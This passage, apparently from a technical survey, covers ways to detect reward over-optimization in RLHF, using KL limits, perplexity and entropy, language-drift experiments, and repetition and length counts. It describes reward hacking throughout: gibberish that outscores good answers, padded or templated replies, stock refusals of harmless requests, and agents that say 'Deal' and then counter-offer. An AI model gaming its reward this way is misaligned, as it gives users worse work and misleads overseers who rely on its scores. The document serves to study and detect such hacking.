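A held-out reward model would be useful alongside a drift monitor because it responds to quality. It can still miss problems, since it learns from the same kind of data as the training reward model and may make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from their later runs. The policies improved significantly, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

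At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness while helpfulness was still under-optimized. A single KL reading couldn't have revealed this problem, because the same policy was past peak quality on some prompts and short of it on others. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A change like that also shifts the KL at which average quality peaks, even if the reward model stays the same.

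### Direct preference methods

Direct preference methods train on pairs of responses with a known preference, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each response, it computes the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It trains the policy to make this log-ratio higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. A coefficient controls how far the policy tends to drift from the reference model.

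Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that have no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The runs with the weakest KL restraint peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing.

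The policies' loss and their accuracy at ranking the preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so these standard training statistics would have been poor guides to quality. The hump also appeared in plots of win rate against an approximation of the reference-first KL. A monitor could therefore use either direction of the KL, provided the calibration runs used the same one.

Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. Two curves can agree over the measured range and still have peaks in very different places beyond it. Calibration runs should therefore continue past the peak so the team can see where it is.

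Model size mattered much more than in Gao's experiments. With the same coefficient, the smallest model drifted further than the larger ones and over-optimized almost immediately. One possible reason is that a DPO policy's log-ratios serve as its reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. In Gao's experiments, the peak came earlier with smaller reward models. IPO generally drifted less than DPO under the same coefficient, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimization.

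Some newer direct methods have no reference model. *RePO* (2025) reports over-optimization even with such a method, but tracks the average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses instead of KL.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes new pairs of responses throughout training. The judges were language models, some of which gave a verdict directly while others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings, on the Elo scale used in chess.

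With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion one at around step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. The larger policies therefore peaked earlier, the opposite of the ordinary DPO result. But this comparison is in training steps, so it doesn't show that they peaked at a lower KL.

The same study used a judge that gave direct verdicts and varied the DPO coefficient, which restrains drift from the reference model. The gold rating peaked at 357 with the strongest restraint, at a logged KL of 0.06, and at 1,122 with the weakest, at a KL of 0.89. The run that drifted most also had the highest peak rating, so a KL limit taken from the most restrained run would have set off a false alarm. The KL figures come from smoothed logs, and the researchers say these figures do not establish a safe threshold.

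Raychev and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of gold ratings. In one configuration that the gold judge rated highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Most readers would probably consider that a fault, but the gold judge evidently didn't penalize it much. If a gold model shares a weakness with the proxy, its score keeps rising after human approval starts to fall, and a KL limit based on that score will be too high.

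### Other rewards, more data and repeated rounds

Later work has found the same basic rise and fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found it in a version of Gao's setup while testing groups of reward models as a remedy. *GRAM* (2025) used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against several reward models. With the standard ones, gold scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose. The paper's own reward model, designed to generalize better, reduced the problem.

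A change in the training algorithm can also move the peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) penalizes only tokens that lie outside the behaviour covered by the reward model's data. The policy avoided over-optimization at larger divergences with this method than with an ordinary KL penalty. Distance from the starting model apparently does less harm if the policy stays where the reward model is reliable.

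Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the amount of preference data affects a sensible KL budget. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the average gain:

1. A policy with a KL of K nats can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. The tightest such limit, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K).
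2. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the data can help the policy choose among about 2pM of them. The best of that many normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two. Once K is well above log(pM), further drift can't extract more gain from the data and risks over-optimization. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, this means that 500 times as much data would justify only about 6 more nats of drift.

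The experiments testing the theory used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

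The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policy. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. PPO reaches a much higher KL for the same improvement, so a team can't use log(pM) as the alarm level for a PPO run.

Many teams repeat RLHF in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and training a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to this case by assuming that a and b stay the same and d adds up across rounds. With k equal rounds, the gain becomes d (a − b·log d + b·log k), so the peak moves to k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. Four rounds would move a peak at 20 nats to about 320 nats.

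Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, so the assumption of constant coefficients looks doubtful. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from early over-optimization, and restarting from the original model was more reliable. A limit from the first round is therefore a poor guide to later ones, and multiplying it by k² would be risky.

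### Carrying a limit to a new run

The evidence best supports reusing a KL limit when the new run has the same reward model, training algorithm, starting policy and mix of prompts as the earlier one, and KL is measured in the same way. Gao and colleagues found consistent peaks under these conditions, and in their setup the limit also held when the penalty coefficient changed.

A team could set the limit by running the recipe several times with different random seeds, continuing each run well past its peak in quality, and measuring quality at regular intervals with people or a gold model. Suppose the peaks come at 24, 30 and 41 nats. An alarm at 12 nats, half the lowest value, leaves room for a new run that peaks somewhat earlier. If the team stopped training there, Gao's reinforcement learning curve implies that it would keep 95% of the possible gain in the run that peaks at 24 nats and 87%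 in the one that peaks at 41. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, a run reaches half the KL of its quality peak after 71% of the steps to that peak. For a peak at step 1,000, an alarm at half the KL would come about 290 steps before the peak.

A new reward model is the change most likely to invalidate the limit, because a modest shift in b moves the peak several-fold. The model's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably show how far to move the limit. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally hard to exploit. In the story-writing experiments, however, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges at every size, but were exploited more. Policies trained against the reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points from their peak by the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained against the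 direct judges.

If only the reward model's size differs, a team may do better to measure b with several small reward models and extrapolate to the larger one than to reuse the number. Gao and colleagues predicted peak gold scores across proxy sizes in much the same way. The prediction needs a wide margin because the KL at the peak depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b is 3.3, a 10% error in that ratio changes the predicted KL by a factor of nearly two.

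A different training algorithm calls for new calibration runs. A divergence limit calibrated on best-of-n would stop a PPO run far too early, while one calibrated on a method that keeps the policy near the reward model's data could let an ordinary PPO run go too far. A new policy size or model family should also be calibrated separately, since experimental results conflict on even the direction of the effect. When the mix of prompts changes, the harmlessness failure suggests that separate limits for each kind of task are safer than one average.

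All these experiments used learned judges or preference data, and their curves describe averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues did not think their policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the curves might break down for policies that could. The curves also do not show what happens when a coding model finds a way to pass tests without solving the problem. This could change the true reward abruptly and at a low KL, so a limit based on gradual over-optimization would give no warning.

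## Perplexity under a reference model and language drift

Perplexity helps distinguish text that has become odd from text that has merely become monotonous, since both can produce the same KL. The perplexity of a text under a language model is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, in nats, that the model assigns to the text's tokens. A model that always had to choose among seven equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 7.

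### Two measurements with one name

Researchers use the word for two different readings of a model in training:

- Output perplexity: the policy writes responses, and the reference model scores them.
- Human-text perplexity: the policy scores a fixed set of texts that people wrote.

Output perplexity rises when the policy generates text that the reference model rarely would, such as broken grammar, invented words or stray symbols. Logging it takes almost no extra compute, because a program that computes KL already has the reference model's log-probability for every token. Human-text perplexity rises when the policy assigns less probability to ordinary human wording, either because training has erased something it had learned or because its probability is now concentrated on a few phrasings. Measuring this requires held-out text and one scoring pass per checkpoint, with no generation.

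Suppose that training on English prompts makes a policy forget most of its French. Its English answers look the same, so output perplexity on those prompts doesn't change, but the policy's perplexity on a French test file rises.

Human-text perplexity is poor at detecting new habits. Suppose the policy adds a sentence of self-praise to 99% of its answers, at a point where human writers stop. The policy now gives a 1% probability to ending the answer there, which adds about 4.6 nats of surprise to each human-written answer. Over a 200-token answer, that is 0.023 nats per token, which raises perplexity by only 2.3%. If the policy adds the sentence to 10% of its answers, the extra surprise is about 0.1 nats per answer, which few teams would notice.

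### Surprise is entropy plus divergence

Output perplexity has an exact relation to KL divergence. As before, p stands for the policy's probabilities and q for the reference model's. The average surprise of the policy's text under the reference model is the average of −log q over tokens drawn from p. Adding and subtracting log p gives:

average of −log q = average of −log p + average of (log p − log q)

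The average of −log p is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its own next-token probabilities are. The last term is the KL divergence with the policy first. So:

surprise under the reference model = entropy of the policy + KL(p ‖ q)

In the three-token example from the section on measuring divergence, the policy's entropy is 0.802 nats and its KL is 0.085. The surprise is their sum, 0.887 nats, which gives a perplexity of 2.43. Text sampled from the reference model has a surprise of 1.030 nats and a perplexity of 2.80. The policy's output has become less surprising despite the drift because the policy now samples the reference model's most likely token more often.

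The same thing can happen on a larger scale. These invented figures are averages per token:

| Case | Entropy | KL | Surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Collapse to safe phrases | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Odd text | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 20 |

The KL is the same in the last two cases, so a KL alarm can't distinguish between them. An alarm that goes off when perplexity passes 10 detects the odd text but not the collapse, in which perplexity halves. A policy that answers every sensitive question with the same polite refusal could be an example of such a collapse.

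A limit on both sides, such as an alarm below 5 or above 10, can still miss drift when changes in entropy and KL cancel. If entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.2 nats while KL rises from 0 to 0.8, the perplexity is still 7.4. Teams should therefore log entropy next to perplexity. The program can estimate both from log-probabilities it already has. Averaging −log q over the sampled tokens estimates the surprise, averaging −log p estimates the entropy, and the difference is the k1 estimate of KL. If the program keeps the full next-token distributions, it can compute the entropy at each position exactly.

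| Entropy | Output perplexity | What to look for in the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Templates, stock refusals, repeated phrasings |
| Falls | Steady or rises | A narrow habit that the reference model rarely shows |
| Steady or rises | Rises | Broken grammar, mixed languages, strange symbols |

None of these patterns proves that a model is hacking its reward. Reinforcement learning normally lowers entropy because it moves probability towards responses that score well. Reasoning models trained with RLVR can also develop strange language while solving problems without exploiting the reward.

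Several details of the measurement can be mistaken for drift. Code and stories have very different perplexities even without training, so the fair baseline is the reference model's own output on the same prompts. A lower sampling temperature also reduces perplexity without any change in the policy. In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the output perplexity from 2.43 to 2.11. The result also depends on whether surprise is averaged before or after exponentiating. Two responses of equal length with surprises of 1 and 5 nats per token have a joint perplexity of 20, but the average of their separate perplexities is 76, because the exponential magnifies the higher surprise.

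Human-text perplexity has a similar decomposition. The surprise of human text under the policy equals the entropy of human writing plus the divergence of the policy from human writing, this time with the human distribution first. The entropy of human writing is unknown but the same for every checkpoint, so a change in surprise on the same test file estimates a change in the divergence. Because the human distribution comes first, this divergence rises mainly when the policy stops using wordings that people use.

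### Negotiating agents

Experiments on language drift established these measures. Language drift is the loss of the ordinary form or meaning of language in a model trained to succeed at a task. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups further trained small networks that had learned from human text, using games that required communication.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value for each person, and neither could see the other's values. They trained a network to imitate these dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the value of the items it won when negotiating with a frozen copy of the imitation model. They kept the partner frozen because updating both agents had made their messages diverge from human language. They also added one round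 of imitation training after every four reinforcement learning updates.

The trained agent averaged 7.1 out of 10 against the imitation model, which averaged 5.4 against itself. The agent's perplexity on human test dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86, or about 0.07 nats per token. Lewis and colleagues warned that such a rise need not mean worse language, because an agent with a different strategy also has different things to say. On a second measure, the agent did slightly better than before, placing the true message higher when it ranked 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a dialogue.

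These readings gave little sign of what happened with real people. Against human partners, the trained agent scored 4.3 on average and reached a deal in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 4.7 and 76.5% for the imitation model. The agents trained or programmed to pursue the reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. A version that also planned ahead often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its partners. Both parts of such a message are fluent English, but "Deal" no longer means that the agent accepts the offer.

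### The translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game that let them measure loss of meaning directly. One network translated French image captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The reward was the probability that the second network assigned to the correct German caption, so it did not require the intermediate text to remain English. The researchers used human English captions for the same images only for evaluation.

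They scored translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 but cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. When they froze the French-to-English network and trained only the other network, the German score still reached 22.37, so about three-quarters of the gain did not require changing the English.

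Without further restraint, the English became strange. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the message called the man "teaching" and kept repeating "table", yet the partner still produced the German word for "man". The messages' perplexity under a separate language model rose quickly, so tracking it would have flagged this run.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English to which the language model assigned high probability. With a model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered to 21.63. Also rewarding messages that let an image-retrieval model match the right picture raised the English score to 23.65 and the German score from 26.88 to 27.87. The system without the image reward had slightly lower output perplexity, so ranking by perplexity would have put it first, even though it had lost more of the meaning. In the example of the old man, its message was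 almost normal English but left out that the jacket was black.

The identity above helps explain why a likelihood reward restrains a model differently from a KL penalty. KL equals surprise minus entropy, so a KL penalty rewards both probable text and entropy. A likelihood reward rewards only probable text, so on its own it favours the single most probable sentence. Lee and colleagues added a separate entropy bonus, but the system with only the language-model reward still used common words more than human English does. Including likelihood in the reward also makes output perplexity much less useful as a warning, because training lowers it directly.

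Some words changed their meaning. One of the unrestrained models wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption had "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. The grammar around "punk" was also broken, which might have set off a perplexity alarm. But the swap itself adds little to perplexity, because it replaces one ordinary noun with another. The researchers saw fewer such swaps in models with the language-model reward, and none in models that also had the image reward.

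In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) used the same game and measured the English by BLEU, surprise under a language model, and how often an image-retrieval model could pick the right picture from 20. In their unrestrained baseline, the German score rose by 11.32 points, the English BLEU score fell by 10.2, and the other two measures also worsened. Almost any of these measures will detect drift this severe.

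Their remedy worked in repeated rounds:

1. A copy of the current model, the teacher, trains on the game for a limited number of steps.
2. The teacher translates a set of French captions into English.
3. The current model, the student, learns to imitate those translations for a limited time.

The short imitation phase tends to pass on the regular patterns in the teacher's language and lose its quirks. The method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. The surprise of the messages fell by 11% but the image-retrieval score stayed flat, so the text had become more probable without conveying more of the intended meaning. A perplexity alarm with a tight lower limit could also have gone off during this run, even though training was going well.

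The same method had improved output perplexity, but a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that it raised the model's perplexity on a corpus of human text. This is likely because repeated imitation narrowed the model's English, so that it wrote safer sentences but gave less probability to the more varied sentences people write.

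### Fluent messages that people misunderstand

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sorted language drift into three kinds and proposed a measure for each:

- Structural drift is loss of fluency and grammar. They measured it with the log-probability of a message under a general language model, which is the same kind of reading as output perplexity.
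- Semantic drift is a mismatch between the words and what they describe. They measured it with the log-probability of the message under a model that also sees the target picture, and with word overlap with human captions.
- Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a human listener and the trained partner interpret a message. They measured it as the gap between the two listeners' success rates.

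In their game, a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to choose the right one. They trained several speakers jointly with a listener network and then tested each with people, collecting 400 human choices per speaker. Guessing would succeed half the time. The results below are for pairs of similar pictures:

| How the speaker was trained | Log-probability of its messages | Human success |
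|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.63 | 78% |
| Captioning, then game reward, no KL penalty | −442.00 | 62% |
| Captioning, then game reward, with KL penalty | −11.75 | 69% |
| Game reward and captioning together, low captioning weight | −18.08 | 71% |
| Game reward and captioning together, equal weights | −10.68 | 69% |
| Frozen captioner, with a learned component that picks the best caption | −10.02 | 86% |

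The speaker without a KL penalty, which wrote strings such as "camping camping", is easy to identify from the language model's scores. For the other speakers, these scores are a poor guide to which one people understand best. Raising the captioning weight made messages far more probable but did not improve human success. The speaker that people understood best wrote slightly less probable messages than the plain captioner, because it mentioned details that distinguished the two pictures. Log-probability still carried some information about single messages. For three of the speakers, including both that combined the game reward with captioning, it differed significantly between messages that people understood and those they didn't.

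Lazaridou and colleagues then prevented structural and semantic drift by allowing the speaker only to choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When only the choosing component was trained, the listener network succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When the image-processing networks of both speaker and listener also learned from the reward, the listener network's success rose to 96% and human listeners' fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener network still picked the right one, presumably through a private convention, such as taking the sentence to mean a yellow hat. A fluency test could not detect this, because every message was a correct sentence written by a person.

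A listener that had not trained with the speaker was a better check. The researchers trained this listener on human captions and kept it fixed, and its success significantly predicted people's success. Bai and colleagues later used a held-out reward model in much the same way to look for over-optimization.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, trained two networks to play a strategy game in which one sent instructions and the other carried them out. The instructor could send only the 500 most common instructions from a collection written by human players, so it could not send ungrammatical messages. Reinforcement learning on wins and losses raised the pair's win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but it also changed how the second network interpreted instructions. When told to build a swordsman, it sometimes built a spearman, a slightly stronger unit. The win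 rate fell to 48.4% when the researchers paired this network with the original instructor, which still used words as people did. Part of that drop may reflect the original instructor's weaker strategy.

They also analysed a minimal version with two messages and two actions. Let a be the probability that the instructor uses the messages in their ordinary sense, and b the probability that the network carrying them out does. The pair succeeds if both use the ordinary sense or both swap it:

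success = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Raising either a or b helps only if the other is above one half. Jacob and colleagues proved that training ends with the meanings swapped whenever a + b starts below 1. This can happen with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, even though the second network mostly understood the words at first. The swapped code earns the full reward, so the networks gain nothing by returning to the ordinary one. Training the same second network with several instructors on different versions of the task removed the problem in this model and reduced it in the strategy game.

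The networks in all these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the worst private codes arose when both sides learned together. In ordinary RLHF the reward model stays fixed during a run, so it can't adapt to new uses of words. But it may already misjudge some text, and the policy can learn to produce it.

### Gibberish that scores above good answers

Modern reward models can give high scores to meaningless text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used an automated search to find such text for a Llama-based reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models. On 100 prompts, GPT-5's answers scored 17.48 on average. Two versions of the search produced gibberish that averaged 33.64 and 43.78, and at least 97.6% of these responses scored above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A second reward model, based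 on Qwen, was also vulnerable.

Random strings averaged −3.42 on the Llama-based model, so it doesn't simply reward unfamiliar text. It gives high scores to particular patterns that only optimization is likely to find. Output perplexity seems best suited to detecting this kind of text, since a reference model should assign a very low probability to mixed fragments of several languages and computer code. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a filter, though, and repetition could weaken it. Much of the gibberish repeats the same fragments, and a language model often predicts a fragment well after several copies of it. The perplexity of a long response could then be moderate even if its opening is extremely improbable. Reporting perplexity for the first hundred tokens separately, or adding a count of repetitions, would reduce this risk.

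A KL penalty may stop a policy from reaching such text, depending on its weight. The better gibberish scores about 26 points more than the GPT-5 answers. With a coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of about 530 nats, or only 0.26 nats per token in a 2,000-token response, cancels that advantage. With a coefficient of 0.001, canceling it takes about 13 nats per token, so the penalty would do little to prevent gibberish. These figures use the raw scores, whereas many training programs rescale rewards first.

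### When hacked responses read well

Much reward hacking produces readable text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows examples from RLHF that are in clear English but are too cautious or too long. One opens with a standard refusal, and another pads an answer about Christmas with good wishes. Such phrases are common in the data that reference models learn from, so these responses could easily have normal or low output perplexity.

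*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar failures in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Some refused harmless or ambiguous requests because the reward was lopsided, and some came to use one template for every input. When the reward depended only on the format of answers about charts, it rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. A fixed template has almost no entropy, so this kind of hacking should resemble the collapse in the table of invented cases, and an alarm for rising perplexity would not detect it.

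Reference likelihood has another limit in best-of-n sampling, because the unmodified model writes even the hacked responses fairly readily. To test whether a response is typical, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to school mathematics problems. The network predicts these features accurately for familiar kinds of response and poorly for unusual ones, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward.

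With 512 candidates per problem, choosing by the reward model alone gave 71.5% correct answers, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. With the correction, accuracy was 81.1%. The wrong answers that the reward model scored highly were often long, orderly explanations that did not follow the required answer format, and the correction ranked these lower. How well the correction worked depended heavily on which features defined "typical". When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

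The correction also shares a weakness of likelihood measures, in that it favours familiar responses even when they are wrong and penalizes unusual ones even when they are right. Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final choices, which combines these effects, but did not report how many hacked responses the correction caught or how many good ones it demoted.

Two other recent studies measure detection more directly, although with signals other than reference likelihood. Their results indicate how well a perplexity alarm would have to perform to be competitive:

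- *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tested a simple statistical classifier on 690 records of AI agents at work. It caught 83% of the hacked ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A language model acting as judge caught 71% at the same rate, on a smaller set of 442 records.
- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 good responses with 500 exploits that had almost equally high proxy rewards. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. A detector that used the reward model's internal features separated them further, at 0.89 and 0.21. These are averages, so they don't translate directly into hit and false-alarm rates.

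*RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets into one benchmark and uses it to test how well language models detect reward hacking without further training. Testing output perplexity on the same examples would take one scoring pass per response if the model that wrote it and its reference model are both available. The results should be separated for unusually high and unusually low perplexity, because gibberish would score high and stock refusals would score low.

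## Repetition, word-frequency and length statistics

A perplexity alarm can miss a response that loops, but counting repeats detects the looping directly. Counting requires only the text, not model probabilities, and a person can check the counts by reading a few responses.

### The main counts on a looping text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The table compares an invented response that loops, "the plan is clear and the plan is clear and the plan is clear", with an ordinary sentence of the same length, "the plan is clear so we can start on Monday if the budget passes".

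| Measure | Looping text | Ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 words | 14 words |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 5/14 = 36% | 13/14 = 93% |
| Distinct 4-grams, as a share of all 4-grams | 5/11 = 45% | 11/11 = 100% |
| 4-grams that repeat an earlier one | 6/11 = 55% | 0% |

The last row counts only the second and later copies of a 4-gram. Counting every copy of any 4-gram that occurs more than once would score the looping text as 100% repetitive, so a team that borrows a threshold also needs to know how repetition was counted when it was set.

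The compression ratio is a text's size divided by its size after compression by a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones. Gzip shrinks the looping text from 61 bytes to about 44, a ratio of 1.4. A fixed header and trailer take up 18 of those 44 bytes. If the loop ran for 100 rounds, the ratio would be more than 35. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which introduces a software package for these measures, defines the ratio this way. Other work inverts it, so in *SPA* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to models through rewritten articles, a lower value means more redundancy.

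Self-BLEU measures how similar a policy's responses to different prompts are. It scores each response against the others with BLEU, the word-overlap score from the translation experiments, and averages the results. If the policy answered a second prompt with the looping text but replaced the first "plan" with "budget", the two answers would share 13 of 14 words, 11 of 13 two-word sequences, 10 of 12 three-word sequences and 9 of 11 four-word sequences. This gives a score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the second answer were the ordinary sentence instead, the score would be 0.19. Self-BLEU can therefore reveal a template that the policy uses across prompts, even if no single response repeats itself.

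### Correcting for length

Most of these measures change when responses merely get longer. The share of distinct words falls because each additional word in a long document is less likely to be new, as the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains. The share of repeated n-grams rises for the same reason. The compression ratio also rises, because gzip has more earlier text to refer to and its fixed overhead matters less.

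*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows how much length affects diversity scores in 500 news articles. Its n-gram diversity score adds the shares of distinct n-grams at each length from one to four words, so the maximum is 4. Full articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the full articles and 2.37 for the openings. The same journalists wrote both, so a policy whose answers grew this much could show a similar drop in measured diversity without any change in style. Self-BLEU had little correlation with length.

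The simplest correction is to cut every text to the same length. *SPA* discards texts under 100 words, cuts the rest to 100 and compares 105 rewritings of each source article per method. Keeping the number of texts equal also matters, because a larger pool gives each phrase more chances to recur. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cut all its summaries to equal length, Llama-2 and StableLM still ranked as the least diverse of six models by compression. Length therefore does not fully explain the low diversity of StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries.

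Cutting off the end of a response can hide a repetition loop that starts late. A monitor could measure the distinct share in the last 100 words as well as the first 100, or average it over a window that moves through the text. As with perplexity, the baseline should be the reference model's output on the same prompts.

Response length is also worth logging. Mean length can rise because the policy reasons more carefully, so it is useful to log the share of responses that hit the length limit as well. For reasoning models, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating the reasoning from the final answer, because token totals often combine the two.

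### Why optimization produces repetition and length

Some rewards count features of a response, so the policy can score higher by producing more of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two responses and name the better one. A correct verdict earned an outcome reward of 1, and a critique similar enough to a human one earned an additional process reward. At first they measured similarity by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to make too many points, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results.

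The researchers then switched to F1, a measure that also penalizes points the human didn't make, and to a learned model that predicted the resulting reward. In longer runs, the critique-writing model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long and its process reward rose unreasonably, while its outcome reward fell. They changed the similarity judge's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

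Counting length and repetition or plotting the two rewards separately would have revealed the problem in this run. Plotting the sum of the rewards could have hidden the worsening verdicts, because the growing bonus could have offset them.

Partial credit encourages the same behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early reasoning steps because those steps earn credit. Its reward for a mathematics problem deducts 0.3 for circular reasoning that doesn't reach the exact answer, and 0.5 for a missing final answer. Because the total can't go below zero, a circular answer that would otherwise earn 0.2 loses only 0.2. Learned reward models can also have arbitrary quirks, and Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens because these raise the score.

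Other scorers favour longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for instance, undervalued edits that made summaries shorter. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with written rubrics, in which a policy satisfies a demand for completeness by writing long answers with little substance.

*CoRe* (2026) traces one such failure. Its policy rewrote search queries for a video service, and a relevance model scored how well videos matched the rewritten query. The policy learned to append clauses that named several things the user might have meant. These extra words raised the reward because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores for word overlap, and the videos that users clicked tended to cover more of these meanings than the ones they ignored. The policy could also write past the length limit without losing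 the reward, because the relevance model received only the text before the cut-off. The reward-like metrics revealed none of this. The remedy reduces the reward for queries above a target length and separately penalizes those that the limit cuts off. A length monitor would need to count words before truncation to detect queries that exceed the limit.

Length hacking can start early. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that added penalties during training as it detected new bad habits. In a creative-writing run observed for 200 steps, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, one for length combined with plot repetition at step 30, and the length penalty again at step 45. At every scored step, an AI judge recorded the share of responses with each habit. This is more flexible than matching words, but it takes more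 compute and its results depend on the judge.

Repetition across responses can also come from the fall in entropy that reinforcement learning normally causes. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction under a fixed rubric. The training reward nearly reached its maximum, but the win rate against the original model stalled after a few hundred steps. Their measure of n-gram repetition rose from 11.51 for the original model to 13.58 for the trained one. When they compared responses in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 steps, repetition fell to 7.52 and the win rate kept improving past step 1,000. The fixed rubric raised repetition by only 18%, so a monitor would need a fairly tight threshold to detect the increase, and whoever set that threshold would have to know how much the measure varies between ordinary runs.

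*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the more often a model has repeated a sentence within a response, the more likely it is to repeat it again. A small increase in the chance of a first repeat can therefore produce many more responses that loop until they hit the length limit.

### Penalties and truncation rules in training

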